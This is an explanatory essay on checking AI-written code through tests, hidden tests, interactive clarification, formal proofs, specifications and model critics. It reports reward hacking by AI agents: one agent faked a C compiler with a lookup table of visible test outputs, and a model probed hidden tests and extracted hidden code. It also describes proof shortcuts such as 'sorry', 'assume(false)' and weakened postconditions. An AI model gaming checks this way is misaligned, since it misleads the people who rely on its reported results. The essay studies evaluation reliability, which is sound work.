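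A well-chosen test input can be more useful than many random ones. For example, a C function that adds 1 to a whole number typically has one problematic input among about 4.3 billion. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a programmer who knows that whole numbers in C have an upper limit can test the largest one directly.

Early code benchmarks for language models had too few tests. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the expanded tests. The expected answers for the new tests came from a reference solution to each problem, and the team found that about 11% of HumanEval's original reference solutions were faulty.

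### Where the right answers come from

An *oracle* is anything used to judge whether a program's output is right, such as an answer worked out by hand, a property the output must have, or a reference program. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle, and it is worst when the same model writes the program and the tests.

For the customer with orders of 100 and 50 and a refund of 50, a model that treats "leaving out refunds" as skipping the refund rows will write a program that returns 75 and a test that checks for 75. If the manager meant 100, the program is wrong, and more tests from the same model would not reveal the error. The property-based test above has this flaw because it checks that deleting refund rows leaves the averages unchanged, which is true only if refunded orders still count.

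Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If the tests came from someone who independently misread one in ten, both would be wrong on only about one request in 100. If the tests are based on the model's reading, they catch none of its misreadings. A second model would probably share some of those misreadings. A model's own tests can still catch slips, because a model that typed a stray `not` in line 6 is unlikely to make the corresponding mistake when it works out that Ana's average is 50.

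*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, cites a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. The respondents found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted unusual cases hard to diagnose, but thought most other faults were easy to identify. Misunderstandings were also harder to fix than other faults.

Tests written by people can also be wrong, so neither a pass nor a failure proves whether a program is correct. *EvilGenie* (2025) used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and found nine whose tests either accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem description. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests can reject valid solutions, because programmers write them to check one particular change.

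### Tests that a model can see

A coding agent usually has access to a project's tests and revises its program until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading the results can then be. They gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. The researchers also had hidden tests that combined the same features in ways the specification required. In a database, for instance, visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test could require both in one query. Their measure is a simple difference:

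gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between the two tended to grow with the size of the task, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the length of a reference solution. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

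Some of this growth may come from having fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one per 96 lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or one per 844. The effect of length might well be smaller if longer programs came with proportionally more tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on a C compiler.

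Zhao and colleagues call the gap *reward hacking*, a term for earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Agents rarely used deliberate tricks. More often, they wrote separate code for each feature, and the features didn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

In the most blatant trick, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up the answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but the automated search selected the table because the genuine compiler passed only 53% of the visible tests. Anyone who opened the file would probably have noticed the table within a minute, so even a brief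 look at the code can catch something that a whole set of tests misses.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, and newer models have since overtaken the ones the agents ran, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. But better models can't make up for a missing kind of test. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 tests that guided its development, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The development tests had checked only whether valid programs ran correctly.

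Hidden tests are useful only if the model can't discover them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to expose the hidden tests, or extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted such cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measure of the model's abilities, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on whether someone examines how a program passed.

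### Solutions that pass but aren't fit to merge

A program can pass its tests legitimately and still not be what the maintainers want. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that uses tests to decide whether a solution is correct. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them.

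METR used this 68% as a baseline to allow for inconsistency between reviewers. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

Some objections were to poor style or to ignoring the project's standards, which the tests weren't meant to detect. In other cases, the change broke something else or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a real fault. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code.

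The gap between passing tests and being ready to merge was wider for larger changes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench Verified solutions that METR sampled. One model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, but none of the pull requests that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge as it stood. The reviewers also checked for tests and documentation, which a project needs even when the program works.

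### Settling the meaning of a request

The shop's manager may be unable to read a Python program but can easily say what the average should be for a particular customer. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called TiCoder that uses such answers to choose between programs. A model writes several programs and several example tests for a request, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the most informative test and asks whether it is right. If the user says yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it discards those that pass. If the user says the result is undefined for that input, it discards nothing.

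To choose a test *t*, TiCoder counts the programs that pass and fail it:

score(*t*) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

The score is 1 when a test divides the programs evenly and 0 when they all give the same result. Suppose the model has written all eight programs that fit the manager's request. TiCoder could show the manager the question, "For orders of 100 and 50 and a refund of 50, should the average be 75?" Four programs return 75 and the other four return 100, so the score is 4/4, or 1. With either answer, the manager rules out half of the programs and decides whether refunded orders count, without seeing any code.

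Asking the manager about a customer who has only a refund would settle whether to list customers with no orders, and asking about an average of 8.333… would settle how to round. If each answer rules out half of the remaining programs, three answers leave one program out of eight, and ten leave one out of 1,024. Each answer can also become a permanent test. The expected result comes from the manager, so it doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the request.

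The idea of learning from answers about examples is much older than language models. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) cites a 1987 algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a text pattern from answers about whether particular strings fit it and whether a complete guess at the pattern is right. If the guess is wrong, the algorithm receives a counterexample. The shop's manager could answer questions about particular examples but could not say whether the complete program was right.

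In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an early version of TiCoder found an example that matched what the user wanted with its first question for 61% of the problems in MBPP and 73% of those in HumanEval. Within ten questions, it did so for 87% and 96%. Fakhoury and colleagues later tried the method on four models, using a reference solution to answer the questions in place of a person. Asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users answer less reliably than a reference solution, so this gain is closer to an upper limit.

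One study had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three tasks with three different assistants. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five written for the same request, or say that none was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. The other two first asked the participant about two example tests and removed the programs that didn't fit the answers.

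| Assistant | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.40 | 328 seconds |
| Yes-or-no questions about a proposed result | 0.84 | 284 seconds |
| Questions asking for the result | 0.64 | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from yes-or-no questions was statistically significant. Answering the questions didn't seem to slow people down, since the differences in time were not significant. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to compare, because correct answers left three or four instead of five. But a random guess among three is right only a third of the time, so the shorter list alone can't explain a score of 0.84. The researchers had selected tests that would rule out one or two wrong programs, and a model may not always supply tests that useful.

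People found it harder to supply the correct result than to recognise it. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]`, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. We don't know how many people would have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A wrong answer removes every correct program, so it is important that users can skip a question.

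In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. This finding may not apply to TiCoder, which shows the expected result itself, whereas those assertions could contain a formula for it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements two lists share. The user rejects a test whose result contains duplicates, which tells TiCoder to remove duplicates. Nine out of ten of Kaufman's programmers missed the same kind of mistake when it was in a formula. In Fakhoury's study, everyone who saw the two incorrect examples for another task rejected them. Concrete results may well be easier to judge, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

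A more serious limitation is that TiCoder looks for questions on which the model's programs disagree. If every program skips the refund rows, they all return 75, and the question about the refunded order gets a score of 0. Richter and Papadakis found many tasks where a model's programs agreed on the wrong behaviour. Asking the model to list different readings of the request before it writes any programs might help, but the list could still omit the one the manager has in mind.

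The manager's answers also apply only to the examples the manager has seen. Suppose the manager chooses 100 because they want to know the value of the orders people keep. Another customer places orders of 100 and 50 and gets a partial refund of 20 on the second. A program that matches refunds to orders by amount finds no order of 20, so it leaves out the refund and returns 75. The manager would probably want 65, the average of 100 and 30, which none of the eight programs returns.

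## Formal proof, and whether the specification says what was meant

No matter how many examples the manager judges, they won't cover every possible list of sales. A formal specification can state a rule that applies to every list. *Formal verification* produces a machine-checked proof that a program follows the rule on every input the proof covers. Few projects used to attempt such proofs because they took so much expert labour, but language models now write millions of lines of them. People still have to decide whether the specification matches what they meant.

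### Proving the refund program correct

A formal specification of a function is usually its contract written in logic. The requirements are called the *precondition* and the guarantees the *postcondition*. Here is a version of the refund program for a single customer, `c`, in the style of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method AverageFor(orders, c) returns (average)
  requires Count(orders, c) > 0
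  ensures average == Total(orders, c) / Count(orders, c)
{
  var total, count, i := 0, 0, 0;
  while i < |orders|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |orders|
    invariant total == Total(orders[..i], c)
    invariant count == Count(orders[..i], c)
  {
    if orders[i].customer == c && !orders[i].isRefund {
      total := total + orders[i].amount;
      count := count + 1;
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  average := total / count;
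}
```

`Count` is the number of the customer's rows that aren't refunds, and `Total` is the sum of their amounts. (Real Dafny would also need definitions of both and the types of the variables.) The `requires` line is the precondition, that the customer has at least one non-refund row, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. `|orders|` is the number of rows, `orders[..i]` is the first `i` of them, and `orders[i]` is the next one.

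A loop can run any number of times, so no verifier could follow every possible run. Dafny relies instead on *loop invariants*, statements that hold before the loop starts and again after every pass. Here, the important ones state that `total` and `count` are right for the rows read so far. Dafny has to establish three claims:

1. The invariants hold at the start. The program hasn't read any rows, so `total` and `count` are 0, which is right for an empty list.
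2. If the invariants hold after *i* rows, they also hold after *i* + 1. A refund or another customer's row changes neither the variables nor the correct values. Any other row adds its amount to both `total` and `Total`, and adds 1 to both counts.
3. When the loop ends, the postcondition follows. By then *i* equals the number of rows, so `total` and `count` are right for the whole list, and the precondition guarantees that the program doesn't divide by zero.

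Dafny passes each claim to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that would make the claim false. If the solver can show that no such values exist, the claim is true for lists of any length. Suppose someone deletes the `!`, which means "not", before `orders[i].isRefund`. A refund of −60 now makes claim 2 false, because the program adds −60 to `total` while `Total` stays the same. Dafny rejects the program even if no one thought to test a refund.

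The solver can also fail to prove a true claim. In this program, Dafny would probably need a hint that the first `|orders|` rows are the whole list. Programmers often have to write such hints, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and most have never learned the logic involved. Writing these hints is one of the jobs that language models have taken over.

A successful proof means the function returns `Total` divided by `Count` for every list that meets the precondition. For the customer with orders of 100 and 50 and a refund of 50, it returns 75, because `Total` leaves out only the rows marked as refunds. If the manager wanted 100, Dafny would still verify the function, even though its result is wrong.

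### Accepting a proof without reading it

Proofs about programs are often much longer than the programs. In CompCert, a verified C compiler, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny. If someone had to read the proofs, formal verification would make the review problem worse.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 1,009 by 1,013 to check that answer. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a model can construct a proof by any method, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against the rules of logic. According to Lean's chief architect, de Moura, users need to trust only the kernel, and they can check a proof with several independently written kernels. Dafny users have to trust more software, because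 Dafny relies on its solver, a much larger program.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an ideal task for language models, because if a model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 years of full-time work to read the proof, but the theorem itself fits on one line.

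A person who accepts a proof this way still has to trust several things besides the kernel, including that the proof proves the stated theorem. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, accepts `assume(false)`, from which anything follows. A model could also change the postcondition to `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, screened models' answers for such tricks and blocked changes to the specification.

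*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) makes the same point about Lean. A successful check shows that the proof fits the statement in the file, but not that the agent kept the statement people intended. GasStationManager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in their own directory and using separate tools to compare the finished proofs with them, so that reviewers can read only the statements.

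A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which could translate a correct program into an incorrect one. One solution is to use a verified compiler, and these are getting easier to produce. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Another solution is to prove properties of the compiled program, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

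Proofs about compiled programs need a model of the processor and the operating system, and that model can be wrong or incomplete. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a small Linux program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Even this program runs a lot of code from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, before its own first line. To compare two pieces of text, glibc uses 316 processor instructions on x86, compared with 14 in a simpler library on a simpler processor.

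The theorem states how every run ends once it reaches the program's own code, but it allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up. It also assumes one specific processor model and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Leip argues that people mostly have to decide only once whether to trust the checker and the machine model, because later proofs can reuse them. Each new program then needs only a review of its own specification.

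People who see only the word "verified" may not notice such limits. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes a researcher's criticism of cryptographic libraries that were presented as verified but had problems, including missing validation checks. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has similar gaps in what its proofs cover, but it states that they cover only parts of its libraries, and it rechecks the proofs automatically whenever the code changes.

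### How much models can prove

Bursuc and colleagues contrast "vibe coding" with *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, and the main results cover more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. The models usually had five attempts per task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

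| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's summary uses the figures in the right-hand column, but someone using a single model would have done noticeably worse. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models struggled with Verus partly because Rust's whole numbers, unlike Dafny's, have a maximum value, so a proof has to rule out overflow. The models had probably seen mostly mathematical proofs in Lean and few about programs.

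On an older benchmark of 782 Dafny programs that lacked the hints the verifier needs, language models' best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. Adding an English description to the formal specification didn't help on the set of tasks where this was tested.

Newer models can handle larger projects. *Vero* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a program that maintains a *Merkle tree*, a structure for detecting tampering with a list of records. The model proved that the program met all 79 specifications. When it had to write the code too, its proofs took up 6,052 lines and included 99 helper theorems of its own, which it could prove once and reuse. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had to generate harder tasks to find ones that its system didn't already solve.

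Most existing software was written without proof in mind, so proving things about code without changing it may be the more useful skill. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) built 159 such tasks from Rust programs and found that agents had trouble with the overall structure of a proof and with specialised knowledge of verification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (May 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software.

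### Proofs for 123 libraries

Five months later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs for code that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests for many open-source projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned each test's expected outcome into a property of the compiled program. For 239 test programs, Claude proved that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Starting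 from existing tests was sensible because their developers had already decided what the programs must never do.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code and guarantee nothing about the old version. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

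The guarantee covers single-threaded programs running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It excludes faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads libraries at start-up, or when the hardware malfunctions. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on other processors and load glibc at start-up.

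The whole project took a few weeks, whereas Anthropic notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 team proved much more. Its proof of *functional correctness* shows that the kernel meets its specification, and Proofcraft (2026), which maintains the proofs, announced in August that they now also cover isolation between programs on a widely used type of processor. A library that returned the wrong answer every time without crashing would pass Anthropic's check. So would the refund program with the stray `not`, as long as every row had the expected fields. Still, work on the scale of Anthropic's project would hardly have been possible a few years ago.

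*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Google DeepMind, used stronger specifications. It proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, again in compiled form. One is *forward secrecy*, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the model of the processor.

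At 400 lines an hour, reading those 26,000 lines would take 65 hours, which is a lot of work but possible. Reading the proofs would take more than 16,000 hours. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

### A specification that allows an empty result

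Even a perfect proof is worthless if the specification asks for too little. Suppose the full refund program, which returns a table called `averages`, has this postcondition:

```
ensures forall c :: c in averages ==>
          averages[c] * Count(orders, c) == Total(orders, c)
```

In words, if a customer is in the table, then the customer's average multiplied by the number of orders equals their total. That sounds right, but the arrow `==>` means "if … then", so the clause demands nothing for customers who aren't in the table. A program that always returns an empty table satisfies it. So does one that lists a customer who never bought anything with an average of a million, because a million times 0 is 0. One more clause rules out both:

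```
ensures forall c :: c in averages <==> Count(orders, c) > 0
```

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the table must contain exactly the customers with at least one order that isn't a refund. This also settles one of the points the manager left open, by excluding customers who have no orders left to average.

People who know the notation make the same mistake. In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet it allows an empty result even when the lists share elements.

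Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from the vericoding benchmark by hand. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that the models had translated badly from another language. In about a quarter of the sample, then, the model had solved a different task from the one intended. The team reported another 4,006 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker and allowed trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of those, compared with 17.9% of the main Lean set.

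A precondition can also be faulty. If no real input satisfies it, the specification requires nothing of the program, so the proof succeeds for any program.

### Testing a specification

Lahiri proposes measuring a specification against examples before any program exists. It is *sound* if it accepts the right output for every example. Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects:

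completeness = (altered outputs rejected) / (altered outputs tried)

Take the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`, whose shared elements are `[2, 3]`, and try five altered outputs:

| Altered output | GPT-4's specification | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[2, 3, 3]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `[2]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[3, 2]` | Accepts | Accepts |

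GPT-4's specification scores 2/5, or 0.4, and the corrected one scores 0.8. Neither constrains the order of the elements, so both accept `[3, 2]`. That is a defect only if the user cares about the order.

Automated checks of this kind found three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. The method depends on the quality of its examples, and somebody has to know the right output for each one. Lahiri stresses that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

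Models can also write useful specifications without capturing everything the user wants. Lahiri cites an experiment on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, where postconditions written by models caught one bug in eight. An established tool that infers such conditions from a program's runs had missed some of the bugs they caught.

*Clover* (2023) compares three accounts of the same program: the code, a docstring, and formal annotations such as postconditions. It accepts them only if all three agree. Dafny first proves that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other comparisons, GPT-4 rebuilds one account from another, as in a round-trip test. For example, to catch a weak specification, GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and a computer compares the outputs of the new and original code on sample inputs. If the annotations allow an empty table, the new program might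 return one and expose the problem.

On small, textbook-style Dafny programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. These are good results for a model from 2023, but short programs with deliberate errors are a fairly easy test. Clover also shares two weaknesses of round-trip tests. The code, docstring and annotations can all reflect the same misreading of the request, and GPT-4 can guess what weak annotations leave out.

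### Can people read specifications?

If people have to trust the specification, they need to be able to read it correctly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods. They read rules written in *signal temporal logic* for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. This notation states what must happen over time, for example, that the agent must reach the flag within ten steps and keep its distance from opponents until then. The participants had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete the task.

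They were right 45% of the time on average, which is poor for what was effectively a yes-or-no question. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. Kaufman's programmers had the same weakness with assertions. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the belief that people can naturally read formal specifications well enough to validate a system with them.

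The result may not fully apply to Dafny, because a postcondition describes a single result, while rules about an agent's movements over time require the reader to imagine many possible games. Familiarity with formal methods also significantly improved accuracy, so reviewers who work with specifications every day may judge them better. Still, the expert reviewers who called GPT-4's specification strong were reading two short lines of Dafny.

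### When a specification is easier to review than code

The case for reviewing specifications is strongest when the result is easy to describe but hard to compute. The specification for a sorting function needs only two short clauses, that the output contains the same items as the input and that they are in order. Both clauses stay the same however complicated the algorithm is, so they still apply if someone replaces it with a faster one.

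Compression looks like another such case. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for inputs under one gigabyte. The three-line theorem would also be true of a program that returns its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing. The Lean version also had to pass zlib's tests, which cover some of what the theorem leaves out.

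A published standard can supply detail missing from a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in Linux conforms to the format's standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how researchers turn the algorithms in cryptographic standards into formal specifications and then prove that Rust code matches them. A reviewer can compare such a specification, clause by clause, with the standard, which many experts have already examined.

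Ordinary business software often has no such document, and its specification can be about as long as the code. With full definitions of `Total` and `Count`, the refund program's specification would take about as many lines as the fourteen-line Python function and would repeat much of its content, such as which rows to skip. Bursuc and colleagues found benchmarks in which the specification simply repeats an implementation. A reader of such a specification can make the same mistakes as a reader of the code. Lahiri adds that it isn't clear what a postcondition should specify for some software, such as a program that responds to events as they arrive.

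Sometimes the only complete specification is another program. Anthropic's project included a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python works. To check it against the standard interpreter, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, involved known exceptions. The proof shows only that the new interpreter follows the formal account, so the evidence that it behaves like Python comes from differential testing.

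*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar limit when a model formalises existing code by itself. In one case it discusses, Claude translated a software package into Lean and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model's version of the code and the specification the model chose. Their employer sells verification services, but the limitation holds regardless.

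The shop's manager can't read Dafny, and a model's English translation of the specification could leave out the detail that matters, but the manager can still test the specification with examples. For orders of 100 and 50 with a partial refund of 20, the manager wants an average of 65. The postcondition of `AverageFor` requires 75, so it fails Lahiri's test of soundness. The manager can find this out before anyone writes the program or proves it correct.

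## Models as reviewers, and whether they can replace human reading

Tests and proofs compare a program with something written in advance. A language model can also read the program alongside the request, as a human reviewer does, and report whatever looks wrong. Researchers call such a model a *critic*. A critic can read thousands of lines in minutes, so it could lift the limit on how much code a team can review. How far a team can rely on it depends on its *recall* (the share of a program's defects that it finds), how often it raises false alarms, and whether it misses the same defects as the team's other checks.

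### OpenAI's first critic for code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model to comment on particular passages of ChatGPT's answers, given the question and the answer. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would get past the check, as `/safedir2` would.

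To train a critic, developers need programs whose defects they already know. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. For example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists, but the altered version returned the same list several times, so adding an item to one added it to all. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered program and made the bug harder to spot if the critic found it too easily.

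The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, noting whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug and whether it invented others. A second model learned to predict their overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings. When CriticGPT was in use, a search procedure generated 28 samples for each program and kept the critique with the highest score:

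score = predicted rating + *λ* × (number of passages commented on)

Raising *λ* gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also raise more false alarms.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the error by itself, and in more than 80% when the bug had been inserted. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who wrote critiques did.

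The natural errors favour people, because a person had already caught each one, while the inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training material and so favour the model. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the libraries involved.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete, edit or add to them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, and there is little sign that they found many bugs it had missed.

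CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors did so for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only the answers it had flagged. The 24% figure also means that most of its complaints about these answers didn't change the rating much.

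The study used short, single-file programs. Today's models are much stronger and can search a whole codebase while they review, so CriticGPT's scores are a poor guide to how well they review, though the trade-off between recall and false alarms remains.

### Defects that every reviewer misses

A team might hope to make up for a critic's misses by adding a second critic. How much that helps depends on a product of two shares:

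missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

Suppose each of two critics finds 80% of defects. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the defects the first missed, so 4% of all defects get past both. If the second misses 60% of the defects the first missed, 12% get past both. Each critic has a recall of 80% in both cases, so measuring their recall separately can't distinguish the two.

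Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how much such misses overlap. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote short Python functions for problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Dong collected 110 functions that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then read each function eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on average. If the readings had missed defects independently, eight of them would have flagged

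1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. In fact they flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of the correct functions. These were harder defects than average, since they had all survived the visible tests, so the low recall matters less here than the gap between 30% and 60%.

Critics from other model families helped, but they also raised false alarms. Over twenty readings, critics from three families flagged 48.2% of the defective functions and 36.0% of the correct ones. None of the readings flagged the other 57 defective functions. Two models that later rated those 57 agreed that in 44 of them, the problem description didn't make clear what the hidden tests required. (One of the two had also run the experiments, so this is weak evidence.) Richter and Papadakis found the same kind of gap in problem descriptions when models agreed on a wrong behaviour. No critic can tell from the refund program's code whether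 the manager wanted 75 or 100, even after repeated readings.

Dong's results also show that a recall figure means little by itself. In one comparison, a stronger model from the company that made Haiku replaced Terra. Its recall after eight readings was 26.4 percentage points lower than Terra's when only findings that the critic considered serious enough to block the code were counted. When all findings were counted, its recall was 59.1%, compared with 34.5% for Terra. The stronger model apparently noticed more defects but blocked the code for fewer of them. It also commented on 34.0% of the correct functions. In another comparison, adding one sentence that told the critic to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of flagged functions from 10 to 25 out of 56. Newer models do improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms somewhat. With four readings each, GPT-6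 Astra's recall was 11.5 percentage points higher than Terra's, with about as many false alarms.

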